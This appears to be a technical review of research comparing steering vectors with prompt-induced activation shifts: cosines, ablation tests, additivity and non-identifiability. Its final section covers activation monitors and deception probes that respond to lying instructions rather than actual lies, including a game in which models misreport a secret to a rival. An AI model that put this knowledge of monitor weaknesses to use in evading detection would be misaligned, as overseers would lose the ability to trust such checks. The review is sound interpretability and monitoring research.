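Davidson and colleagues extracted function vectors from demonstrations and from instructions for about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and compared the two at the level of attention heads. For each kind of prompt, they chose the 20 heads that most increased the probability of the right answer. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the instructions after seeing demonstrations of each task, so the instructions weren't fully independent of the demonstrations.

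Demonstrations and instructions had seven of these heads in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. The overlap is therefore larger than chance would produce, but most of the important heads differ. Part of the difference may come from the selection, which used different uninformative baselines for the two kinds of prompt.

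The number of shared heads doesn't measure the angle between the directions, because different heads can write the same direction into the activation. Davidson and colleagues also compared the average outputs of the heads that did overlap. Short and long instructions produced more similar outputs than instructions and demonstrations did, and the similarity between instructions and demonstrations was generally higher in later layers. It may be higher there because later layers are closer to the answer, which is the same for both prompts. If so, comparing the two at a late layer will show more agreement, but more of that agreement will come from the shared answer.

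### The price of leaving out the instruction

Ye and colleagues found that written answers make poor steering vectors, although they seem to be the most natural independent material because they show the behaviour without naming it. They built vectors from three kinds of text: an instruction with a question, the same with an answer that shows the behaviour, and the answer alone. For the readout, they used either the last token or the average over all tokens.

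The targets were 11 things to mention, such as cats or coffee, seven personas and styles, refusal, and nonsense. The success rates below are averages over the same three models as for tail subtraction and over several formulas for turning activations into a vector:

| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
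| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

As with tail subtraction, the best source is also the one that overlaps most with a prompt-induced shift, because it contains an instruction and its activations are read at the last token before the answer. The two sources without an instruction did worst. The order was different in Qwen2.5-7B, where the average over instruction, question and answer came first, at 0.527 against 0.506 for the source that otherwise did best. Ye and colleagues also note that Chen and colleagues, whose work on persona vectors covered only a few traits, reached a different conclusion about source texts.

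Ye and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a useful vector captures what the model is about to do rather than what it has already written. In many tasks the two are hard to separate. While a model writes an angry answer, it is always about to write the next angry word, so the average activation over the answer includes some of this preparation. To separate them, they used 16 tasks that are finished after one short answer, such as giving the antonym of a word. For "big", they took either the activation just before the model would answer or the average activation over a text that already contained "small". Vectors from before the answer steered far better, whether the prompt contained an instruction, three worked examples or both.

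This makes a low cosine harder to interpret. If a vector from written answers is nearly orthogonal to the shift from an instruction, steering and prompting may work differently, or the vector may not steer the model. A researcher therefore has to check that the vector changes behaviour before interpreting the cosine.

Worked examples, with activations read just before the answer, look like a better choice of independent material because they leave out the instruction without changing the readout position. However, they don't work equally well for all behaviours. In the main tasks, Ye and colleagues found that three examples alone produced weaker vectors than an instruction did, and suggest that examples alone may not reliably get the model to show the behaviour.

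### Similar steering from dissimilar vectors

To test their vectors, Braun and colleagues added each one while the model answered 500 new questions per dataset, always in the same plain format. They measured how much the vector raised the logit (the model's raw score before conversion to a probability) of the answer that matches the behaviour, relative to the other answer. Vectors from all seven prompt types raised it on average, and no type was clearly better than the others. These results don't support the idea that most of the vectors missed the behaviour, despite the low cosines.

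None of the prompt types produced a reliable steering vector. Depending on the prompt type, between 29% and 43% of the test samples moved in the wrong direction. This share varied more with the behaviour, from 3% to 50% across individual datasets. For the six datasets that were hardest to steer, about half the samples moved the wrong way, and some prompt types had a negative effect on average.

The vectors' effects were also less alike than the averages suggest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that the success of different prompt types was strongly correlated across datasets, often above 0.8, so if one type steered a behaviour well, the others usually did too. The correlations across individual samples were much more mixed, and vectors from five examples alone had negative correlations with many other types. Vectors that could steer the same behaviour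 therefore often worked on different questions.

These results come from single-token answers by one model, released in 2023. Braun and colleagues also used most vectors at their original length, so differences in effect may reflect length as well as direction. Their design is worth repeating, but the exact ranges may not hold for current models or longer answers.

A newer experiment on written text had a similar result. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for "evil" from the base model OLMo-3-7B using three kinds of material: their standard descriptions of the character Alex, dialogues that stop just before Alex's next turn, and stories that the model continues after seeing examples. The three vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5.

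The choice of answers doesn't explain these low values. Filtering the answers with a different judge model produced similar vectors, with cosines to the old ones of 0.99 for descriptions, 0.93 for dialogues and 0.98 for stories. The filter kept 72% of the pairs from descriptions, 28% of those from stories and 14% of those from dialogues.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then steered the model with each vector on test prompts of all three kinds. The table shows the increase in the evil score, on a scale from 0 to 100:

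| Vector from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

All the increases were statistically significant except for the dialogue vector on stories (p = 0.064). On dialogues, the vector from stories scored higher than the one from dialogues when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the dialogue vector had the highest score on dialogues, at 47.8 compared with 33.9 for the story vector.

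The vectors also produced different kinds of evil. In OLMo-3, steering with the description vector produced more answers in which someone lashes out after an insult, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little sadism. Some of the distance between the vectors may therefore come from what "evil" means in each material, rather than from format or wording. This pattern did not hold in a second model, Apertus-8B, where sadism was more common with the dialogue vector, although the cosines between the vectors were again below 0.5.

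If two vectors carry different information about a task, adding both should help more than adding one. Davidson and colleagues tested this by adding the function vectors from demonstrations and instructions at the same layer. The combination beat either vector alone in every model they tested this way except the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding two vectors also makes the intervention stronger, so as a control they added the same vector twice. In some models and test settings, this worked about as well as adding the two different vectors. At least some of the benefit therefore comes from strength, and they leave open how much comes from different information.

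The two kinds of vector also work in different settings. In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts without instructions or examples. But they did much worse than vectors from demonstrations on prompts with ten wrongly labelled examples.

Davidson and colleagues also chose the heads with one kind of prompt, instructions or demonstrations, and recorded their outputs with the other. These mixed vectors were always less accurate than the ordinary ones, but the drop was usually smaller when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from demonstrations than in the reverse case. The exception was the test with wrongly labelled examples in the base models. Heads with little effect on either kind of prompt brought no benefit, so the choice of heads mattered.

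The heads that matter for instructions play some role in demonstrations, but the heads that matter for demonstrations are less useful for instructions. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show this difference. It is therefore useful to run the steering test both ways, taking the vector from each material in turn.

### When the model changes as well

Besides changing the text, a researcher can take the vector and the shift from different versions of a model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did the steering half of this comparison. They extracted vectors for four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B and added them to the finished chat model. They used third-person descriptions without a chat template to extract the vectors, while the chat model answered questions in its usual format.

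A usable vector first appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. Even very early vectors could steer the chat model, though later ones generally had a stronger effect. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the same persona's vector from the end of pretraining.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the same descriptions and questions throughout, and only the model and the answers it wrote changed, so the 0.3 doesn't measure agreement between different materials. The shared text could account for some of the agreement, so the fair baseline is the cosine between an early vector for one persona and a late vector for another. That baseline may not be close to zero, because the evil and impolite vectors moved in parallel on a two-dimensional map of the vectors' development.

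The figure also refers to the last pretraining checkpoint, not the chat model. It therefore leaves out the comparison most relevant to circularity, which is between a vector from an early checkpoint and the shift that a system prompt causes in the chat model. These would share neither weights nor chat template, and the researcher could also use different questions for each. The angle between them would be hard to interpret if training had rotated the activations, but the steering results suggest that enough of the direction survives to make the comparison worthwhile.

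This kind of transfer does not always work. In Apertus-8B, evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat model, although early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked. Davidson and colleagues transferred vectors the other way, adding instruction vectors from fully trained models to the corresponding base models. Accuracy rose substantially in three base models but changed little or fell slightly in the Llama-3.2 models.

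### Learned features chosen with the same instruction

The features of a sparse autoencoder, the learned directions from which it rebuilds activations, are a partly independent source of steering vectors. The autoencoder's training doesn't depend on which instruction a researcher later studies. But the researcher still has to choose a feature, and that choice can depend on the instruction.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared sparse autoencoder features with difference-of-means vectors in the Gemma 2 models. Xie ran the model on requests with and without each instruction and listed the most active features at the last token. Features listed only when the instruction was present became candidates for steering. Xie computed the difference vector from the same pairs of requests.

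The cosines between the feature and the difference vector were 0.49 for writing in capitals, 0.50 for lower case and 0.45 for JSON. For answering in a given language, they ranged from 0.30 for Hindi to 0.52 for Italian. For limits on answer length, the cosine was only 0.10. A separate test of step-by-step mathematical reasoning used prompts with worked examples instead of instructions, and the cosines were 0.22 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Gemma-2-9B.

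Some of this agreement follows from how Xie chose the features. If the autoencoder is accurate, the difference vector is approximately

v = sum over features of (average change in the feature's activity) · (the feature's direction).

If the feature directions are orthogonal and have unit length, the cosine between the difference vector v and one feature is the change in that feature's activity divided by the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Choosing a feature because the instruction makes it more active therefore favours one with a high cosine. If the instruction changes k features by the same amount, each has a cosine of 1/√k with v, which is 0.45 for five features and 0.10 for a hundred. Real features aren't exactly orthogonal, but the calculation suggests that Xie's figures may also measure how much of the instruction's effect is concentrated in the chosen feature.

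The cosine also poorly predicted how well the feature would steer. For capitals, the model followed the instruction in 81.6% of cases when steered with the best feature, compared with 65.5% with the difference vector and 70.1% with the written instruction. For JSON, where the cosine was only slightly lower, the rate was 43.9% with the best feature and 97.6% with the difference vector.

A feature that turns on with an instruction need not represent what the instruction asks for. One feature turned on with the instructions for all ten languages that Xie studied, so it can't represent German or Thai in particular, and Xie didn't use it for steering. It may belong to the general instruction part. But the example instruction for German was "Please respond using only the German language, no other language is allowed", and if the other nine followed the same pattern, the feature could just as well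 represent the wording they share.

The cosine between two difference vectors is a useful baseline for the cosine between a difference vector and its feature. The instructions to write in capitals and in lower case are opposites, but their difference vectors had a cosine above 0.5, at least as high as the cosine between either vector and its own feature. Xie takes this as a sign that the two instructions concern closely related aspects of format. They also share much of their text, since both ask for a response in English and then specify the kind of letters. Because each vector was computed by subtracting the activations without any instruction, the effect of all that shared text remains in both.

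## Testing by intervention instead of by angle

The way a researcher makes a steering vector can determine its cosine with a prompt-induced shift, but not how adding it changes the model's behavior. Suppose the researcher subtracts a model's activations without an instruction to be concise from its activations with one. If adding the resulting vector makes the model answer new questions more briefly without the instruction, the subtraction didn't guarantee that result. In a network with random weights, the cosine could still be 1, but adding the vector wouldn't make the output concise.

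This holds only if the input contains no instruction for the behaviour and the test questions weren't used to make the vector or to choose the layer and strength. Even then, success doesn't show which part of the vector is responsible, because adding the vector adds the wording and general instruction parts along with the trait part.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes adding a direction to test whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it to test whether it is necessary. Researchers can also combine the steering vector with the prompt.

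| Test | Instruction in the input? | What it can show | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector | No | The vector can produce the behaviour | Random vector of equal length; vector from an unrelated instruction |
| Remove the direction | Yes | The prompt's effect depends on the direction | Unrelated direction that removes an equal amount; same removal without the prompt |
| Add the vector to a prompted run | Yes | The two effects add up, or one depends on the other | Prompt alone; vector alone; random vector with the prompt |

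### Adding the vector without the prompt

Adding a random vector of the same length shows what any disturbance of that size would do. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) used this control for a vector that makes Gemma-2-9B explain things by analogy. The vector raised the overall score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors left it unchanged. The vector also increased the use of analogies in creative writing, where the prompts didn't invite them.

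A vector made the same way from an unrelated instruction is a better control for the general instruction part than a random vector, because it contains that part and a random vector doesn't. If the unrelated vector also makes answers more concise, the effect isn't specific to the trait. To test the wording part, a researcher could use a request with the same key word but a different purpose, such as "Define the word 'concise'".

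Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) show how much such cues can contribute in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four models in two gambling tasks. In one, the model chooses how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to inflate a balloon. Going further brings more reward but risks a loss. Some of the steering vectors came from instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible".

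The control was eight random directions per model, added at the same layers and strengths. An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the mean of the random directions' effects, in the intended direction. The instruction vectors met this criterion in 11 of 16 combinations of method, model and task.

The example instruction asks for a large number of cards as well as for risk. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built twelve directions for possible shortcuts, such as task wording and quantity, and removed them from the vectors. Only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%). They note that choosing a larger quantity may be part of following the instruction, so the other 68% isn't necessarily an artefact. Still, the original effect was poor evidence of a general willingness to take risks.

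The result also depends on what the researcher measures. Vectors from descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personality profiles changed the models' answers to personality and risk questionnaires in 31 of 40 combinations, but changed behaviour in the gambling tasks in none of 40. With questionnaires alone, these vectors would have seemed sufficient to produce risk-taking.

Accuracy can mislead in a similar way. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (Horiba, Cho and Yakoh, 2026) averages h(p, x) − h(x) over questions in classification tasks, where p is either an instruction or demonstrations. It splits the average into a part that favours all the permitted labels over other words, a part that favours the right label over the wrong ones, and a remainder. In a task with two equally common labels, the first part alone could raise accuracy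 from near zero to 50% without helping the model classify anything.

When Horiba and colleagues added the two label parts separately, each had the intended effect on the model's scores for possible next words. This follows partly from how they made the two directions. They built both from the output weights that turn activations into scores for the labels, so adding the first direction raises those scores almost by definition if the later layers pass it on. An intervention can therefore also be partly circular if its direction comes from the same output that the test measures.

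Averages can also hide opposite effects on individual questions, as in the tests by Braun and colleagues, where many samples moved the wrong way.

### Removing the direction while the prompt is present

To remove the direction of v from an activation h, a researcher subtracts the component of h along v:

h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v.

Subtracting h's component along v leaves a vector orthogonal to v. For example, if v = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the result is (0, 4). To remove several directions, the researcher first replaces them with orthogonal ones that span the same space, then subtracts the component along each.

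Removing a control direction should take away a component about as large as removing v does. Matching its length to v's doesn't ensure this, because length cancels out of the formula. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with an activation, so removing it barely changes the activation. An unrelated steering vector with a projection similar to v's is a stricter control.

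Complete removal can also go too far. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) without the prompt and (5, 4) with it. Setting the component along v to zero gives (0, 4), which is further from the unprompted activation than the prompted one was. If the behaviour disappears, the cause may be this overshoot rather than the loss of the prompt's effect. A more precise intervention returns the component to its unprompted value:

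h′ = h(p, x) − ([h(p, x) − h(x)]·v / ‖v‖²) v.

In the example, this gives (3, 4).

The choice of v matters as much here as it does for a cosine. In the additive example, where the trait, general instruction and wording parts have squared lengths of 1, 2 and 3, resetting the component along different vectors removes these shares of an instruction's shift:

| Source of the vector | Trait part removed | General instruction part removed |
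|---|---|---|
| Same wording, minus no instruction | 100% | 100% |
| Another wording, minus no instruction | 50% | 50% |
| Another wording, minus the opposite instruction | 40% | 0% |
| Unrelated instruction, minus no instruction | 0% | 33% |

Using the same wording is circular again, because the reset undoes the prompt's whole average shift at that layer and token. A change in behaviour then shows only that the prompt works through its effect there. Subtracting the opposite instruction gives the most specific test. With either kind of held-out wording, a prompt may keep much of its effect simply because the removal was incomplete. Averaging the vector over 20 other wordings would raise both figures in the second row from 50% to 95%.

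Three experiments from 2026 come close to this design. *From Geometry to Behavior* took prompts that naturally elicit analogies and subtracted the analogy vector at strengths of 0.5 and 1. The analogy score fell from 3.22 to 2.41. But subtracting a fixed amount doesn't test necessity, because it can counteract a prompt that works through a different direction. For example, suppose the behaviour depends on the sum of an activation's two entries. A prompt that shifts the activation by (0, 1) doesn't move it along the vector (1, 0), yet subtracting that vector cancels the prompt's effect. The study also added random vectors but did not subtract any.

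*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction by projection. The researchers computed it from 50 items, tested it on another 50, and then swapped the two halves. Without intervention, the model's answers "derailed", in the paper's term, on 21 items in one half and 23 in the other. Removing the direction reduced these numbers to 9 and 5, while removing a random direction gave 19 and 23. All three conditions used the same items, and none left out an instruction, so the test links the direction to the behaviour but not to an instruction's effect on it.

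*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) has better controls, but the behaviour came from fine-tuning rather than a prompt. A Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers more broadly, about 21% of the time. Removing its misalignment direction reduced the rate to about 10%. Random removals that harmed coherence equally left the rate near 22%, and removing a direction taken from a model fine-tuned on different data didn't eliminate the behaviour. The 10% figure comes from the layers where removal had the largest effect, so it may be somewhat too favourable.

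None of the three builds a vector from some wordings of an instruction and then removes it while the model follows a different wording. That experiment would most directly test whether prompting depends on the steering direction.

### Removing one vector's direction from another

Ye and colleagues tested whether answer-based vectors work because they partly capture what the model is about to do. They applied the projection formula to steering vectors instead of activations. For each model and target, they took the leading principal component of differences between activations just before the target behaviour, removed it from an answer-based vector, and repeated the steering test.

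| Source of the vector | Model | Success before | Success after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | Gemma-2-9B | 0.521 | 0.305 | 41% |
| Prompt and answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.231 | 0.149 | 35% |
| Prompt and answer | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.527 | 0.334 | 37% |
| Answer alone | Gemma-2-9B | 0.281 | 0.208 | 26% |
| Answer alone | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.119 | 0.087 | 27% |
| Answer alone | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.193 | 0.123 | 36% |

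Ye and colleagues emphasise that the vectors from prompts and answers lost more. This is true in absolute terms, but those vectors also started higher. The relative losses are much closer to each other, and in Qwen they are nearly equal.

The study didn't remove a control direction. Removing a random direction would have been too weak a control because it would have left the vectors almost unchanged. A better control would be to remove the direction for another target, such as the "dog" direction from the "coffee" vector. If success fell just as much, the two vectors would share something general about being ready to answer, not the content of the answer. The study also doesn't show whether following an instruction depends on the direction it removed, because the researchers never removed that direction while the model was following one.

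A vector's effect can also depend on a direction that the vector doesn't contain, if later layers produce that direction in response. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore removed directions from the vector before adding it and, separately, from the activations at every layer and token during the run. Comparing the results distinguishes overlap between vectors from dependence that arises later in the computation.

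The vectors that changed gambling behaviour were nearly orthogonal to those that changed questionnaire answers. When the researchers removed either group's directions, the other group kept between 92% and 102% of its effect, so in this case a low cosine did coincide with separate effects.

### Combining the vector with the prompt

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how steering and worked examples act together. In each example, the answer to a yes-or-no question fits a certain persona, such as a psychopathic one. The model then answers another question while the researchers add a steering vector. With N examples and steering strength m, their equation for the odds of an answer that fits the persona is

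log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−k).

Here b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and k describe how the effect of the examples grows. If k is between 0 and 1, each example adds less than the one before. The equation comes from Bayes' rule, under which the log-odds of a hypothesis given the evidence are its prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change in the prior and examples as evidence. The steering term is linear because they assume that a linear classifier could compute the log-odds from the activation.

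With invented values of a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, the model would need 36 examples to reach even odds. Steering at strength 1 would reduce this to 16, and steering at strength −1 would raise it to 64.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and five persona domains: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues tested up to 128 examples at 29 steering strengths and averaged the results over 100 sequences of examples. They fitted the equation separately for each domain, leaving out about three neighbouring strengths at a time, and used it to predict the results at the strengths they had left out. The average correlation between the predictions and the model's actual probabilities was 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B.

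These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the held-out strengths lay between strengths the researchers had used for fitting, and the probabilities formed a smooth surface with long flat stretches. Many other equations would probably have done well too. Predicting how many examples the model needs to reach even odds is a harder test, and the correlation was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 for Qwen. Additivity also has limits, since answers approached chance at large strengths even after many examples.

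The vectors and the worked examples came from the same persona datasets. Each vector was the mean activation for questions with answers that fit the persona minus the mean for questions with the opposite answers. The worked examples were also questions with fitting answers, and Bigelow and colleagues don't say whether they kept the two sets of questions separate from each other or from the test questions. The result may therefore not extend to other ways of eliciting the persona, although the overlap doesn't determine how the model will answer.

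Additivity also does not show that steering and examples use the same direction. Suppose the log-odds are w·h plus a constant, with w = (1, 1). A steering vector (1, 0) and the shift (0, 1) caused by the examples each raise the log-odds by 1. Together they raise the log-odds by 2, even though the two vectors are orthogonal. The equation is compatible with any angle between them.

In the psychopathy domain, Bigelow and colleagues extracted new vectors from questions that followed worked examples, and the cosine with the original vector dropped sharply after the first example. The new vectors also steered less well at the original length. This shows that the extracted direction depends on the context, but it doesn't compare the vector with the shift that the examples cause. A removal test would be more informative. In the two-dimensional case, resetting the component along (1, 0) would leave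 the examples' effect intact.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) appears to contradict additivity. Under a prompt for an evil persona, adding a direction raised the rated evilness of the answers from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the default assistant persona, the rating stayed around 1.02, at the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength. The paper concludes that the direction amplifies the active persona and doesn't itself represent evil.

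An additive effect could look the same. Adding 4 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 98%, but it raises a probability of 0.005% only to 0.27%, a change that a rating scale wouldn't detect. A better test of additivity would use log-odds and prompts whose results are far from both ends of the scale.

### Different directions with similar effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't determine a unique steering vector. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores, or logits, with respect to the activation. For a small addition,

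new logits ≈ old logits + αJv.

If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Their theorem states that infinitely many vectors, none of them a multiple of v, are equivalent to v in this linear approximation. It has three stated assumptions:

- The network is differentiable almost everywhere.
- The prompts are varied enough to bring out different levels of the trait.
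- J has a rank of at least 1, so that steering can affect the output.

The proof also requires the rank of J to be smaller than the number of entries in an activation. J varies from prompt to prompt, so two steering vectors that differ by v₀ would be equivalent on every prompt only if Jv₀ = 0 for every prompt's J. Venkatesh and Kurapath support a low rank by reporting that activations from 200 prompts varied substantially along only 57 to 139 directions. But this measures how activations vary, not which additions the model ignores, and they acknowledge that they haven't verified the connection. If each prompt contributed one activation, the activations couldn't have spanned more than 200 directions, whatever the rank of J.

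A comparison of average trait scores doesn't need these conditions. For small additions, adding v changes the average score on a fixed set of questions by the inner product of v with a single vector, the average gradient of the score. Any component orthogonal to that gradient has no effect on the average. Suppose v₀ is orthogonal to both the gradient and v, and is twice as long as v. Then v + v₀ and v − v₀ change the average score equally, although the cosine between them is (1 − 4)/(1 + 4) = −0.6.

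Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added random directions orthogonal to each steering vector and compared the models' answers on 100 held-out prompts. The trait scores differed on average by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, below the 0.2 they had set as negligible. They also compared difference-of-means vectors with principal components from the same prompts. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

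Such small differences show equivalence only if steering itself changes the scores much more. The two sentiment vectors in Llama, which have a cosine of −0.54, would also look equivalent if neither had much effect.

A separate test of the logits counts against the stronger claim that the outputs are identical. In Qwen, adding an orthogonal vector of the same length as v moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as v did. In Llama, it moved them 54% to 84% as far. So these directions did affect the models' outputs, even if the classifiers detected little change in the trait.

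Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that these changes were smaller than the distance between the logits under v and those under a random vector, with ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. Much of this difference is geometric, because two orthogonal vectors of equal length are √2 lengths apart, while v and v + v⊥ are one length apart. A model that responded equally to all directions would therefore give a ratio of about 0.71, and all the ratios for Qwen were close to that.

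*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, the July 2026 study of hints in prompts, has examples of different vectors with similar effects. The researchers steered models to mention, in their written reasoning, a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The effect was reliable only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. Vectors made in four different ways raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points on MMLU, a set of general knowledge questions. Two were differences of means, and the other two were optimised to make chosen completions more likely.

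The cosines between the optimised and difference-of-means vectors were at most 0.04 in absolute value. But the researchers computed them for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the main difference-of-means vector raised mentions by only 6 points, with a 90% interval of about 9 points either way. The clearest evidence that the two kinds of vector have similar effects therefore comes from a different set of questions than the evidence that they point in different directions.

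In the study's second example, a vector from a set of reasoning problems called BBH increased mentions on MMLU even though its cosine with the MMLU vector was 0.04. However, the BBH vector came from layer 3 and the MMLU vector from layer 10. The effect of adding a vector at layer 3 passes through several layers before it reaches layer 10, where the resulting shift may be much closer to the MMLU vector. Measuring that shift would show whether the two vectors act through different directions.

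In all three models, a transferred vector's effect depended far more on the setting where the researchers tested it than on the setting it came from. The effect correlated with that of the test setting's own vector at 0.87 across hints and 0.97 across question sets, but with the transferred vector's effect in its original setting at only 0.11 and 0.22. The high correlations are partly due to a shared baseline, because the researchers subtracted the same unsteered answers to compute both effects. When they measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75, partly because the samples were smaller.

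A general disturbance could also have an effect that depends on the questions but not on the vector, and the listed experiments don't include steering with a random vector. On MMLU, at least, a disturbance seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 29% of the answers gained a mention of the hint with steering and only 3% lost one. On GPQA, 22% gained a mention and 16% lost one.

Vectors pointing in different directions can also share a mechanism in later layers. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that refusal vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.10 to 0.42 acted through largely interchangeable sets of connections in the model.

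### What a low cosine can refute

A low cosine can refute the claim that steering reproduces the prompt's activations at the layer and token where the researcher measured it. If c is the cosine between the vector and the prompt-induced shift, then even at the best strength the error is

√(1 − c²)

times the length of the shift. With c = 0.3, the steered activation is still 95% as far from the prompted one as the unsteered activation was. The researcher has to rule out sampling noise and mismatched readout positions first, but doesn't need a behavioural test to reject this claim.

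A low cosine can't refute the claim that the vector captures what makes the prompt work. In the additive example, a perfect vector, containing only the trait part, would have a cosine of 1/√6 = 0.41 with the shift from an instruction. A worse vector, containing only that instruction's general and wording parts, would have a cosine of √(5/6) = 0.91.

The removal test can help explain why a vector that steers well has a low cosine with the prompt's shift. Suppose resetting the component along the vector weakens the prompt's effect, but an equally large reset along an unrelated direction doesn't. Then the prompt depends partly on the vector's direction, and the low cosine comes from the rest of the shift. If the prompt keeps its full effect, it probably works through other directions at that layer. But a backup route could also have taken over after the removal, so this result is weaker evidence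 than a clear loss of the behaviour.

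## Using a prompt-derived direction to monitor a model

A steering vector can also be used to monitor a model. The researcher projects the model's activations onto the vector without changing them, and treats a high score as a sign that the model is showing the trait or is about to. *Persona Vectors in Games* averages the activations over an answer before projecting them, so its score describes text the model has already written. A researcher can instead take the score at the last token of the prompt to predict the trait before the model answers. Anthropic says that monitoring activity along one such direction can detect when a model begins to drift towards another character.

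If the direction comes from instructions, however, a high score may only mean that the input contains a similar instruction.

### Why a correlation with requests is weak evidence

Suppose a researcher extracts a sycophancy vector from instructions to flatter and instructions not to. To validate it, they write new system prompts that ask for sycophancy at levels from 1 to 5, and find that the score rises with the level. Let R be the level that the prompt requests and B the level that the answers show, and write

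score = aR + bB + noise.

If the model does exactly as it is told, its behaviour B equals the request R, and the score is (a + b)R plus noise. The correlation is then the same whether the score depends only on the request (b = 0) or only on the behaviour (a = 0). We should expect a to be positive, because the vector is the difference between activations for prompts at the two ends of the same scale. The validation largely repeats that subtraction at intermediate strengths.

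Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses the term perfect aliasing for two labels that agree on every example used to fit a detector. Take a detector trained on equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions. The labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree in a share

½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of the cases, where d₁ is the rate of lying under the honest instruction and d₂ the rate under the deceptive one. With rates of 5% and 90%, the share is 92.5%. A detector that recognised only the instruction would look like a lie detector with 92.5% accuracy.

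*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes one such method. It places the same factual statement after an honest or a dishonest system prompt, as if the model had written it, and trains a linear probe (a classifier that scores activations along one direction) to predict which prompt came before. It leaves out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe can't use whether the statement is true. Since the statement is the same after both prompts, the probe can learn only from the shifts that the prompts cause. Whether it also detects lies depends on how similar the model's activations are when it is told to lie and when it actually lies. Jayabahu cites the paper's finding that the choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance across about 2,000 probes.

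Models don't always behave as a prompt requests. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), prompts for a personality trait clearly changed how models described themselves, but it was mostly not possible to tell from their behaviour in other tasks whether they had received such a prompt. A score that tracked the request would still have risen.

### Cases that separate the request from the behaviour

A monitor might respond to the mention of a trait, to a request for it, or to the trait itself. The table shows the score each kind of monitor should give.

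| Case | Monitor of the mention | Monitor of the request | Monitor of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for flattery, model flatters | High | High | High |
| Same prompt, model doesn't flatter | High | High | Low |
| Prompt forbids flattery, model doesn't flatter | High | Low | Low |
| No instruction, model flatters | Low | Low | High |

Validation with prompts of varying strength stays in the top row, where all three agree.

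Jayabahu tried the comparison under a fixed instruction. In a simple game, the system prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which it must tell to an ally and misreport to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes on honest and deceptive instructions, then tested them only on answers to rivals under the deceptive instruction, some of which were false and some true. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance. Only two of the five held-out wordings produced at least 25 answers of each kind, and their AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. In the second case, true answers nearly always scored as more deceptive than false ones. Two values can't establish how often such probes fail, but a separate control also suggests that the probes respond to the instruction rather than to lying. When Jayabahu inserted answers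 that stated no value, so there was nothing to lie about, the probes still told the instructions apart.

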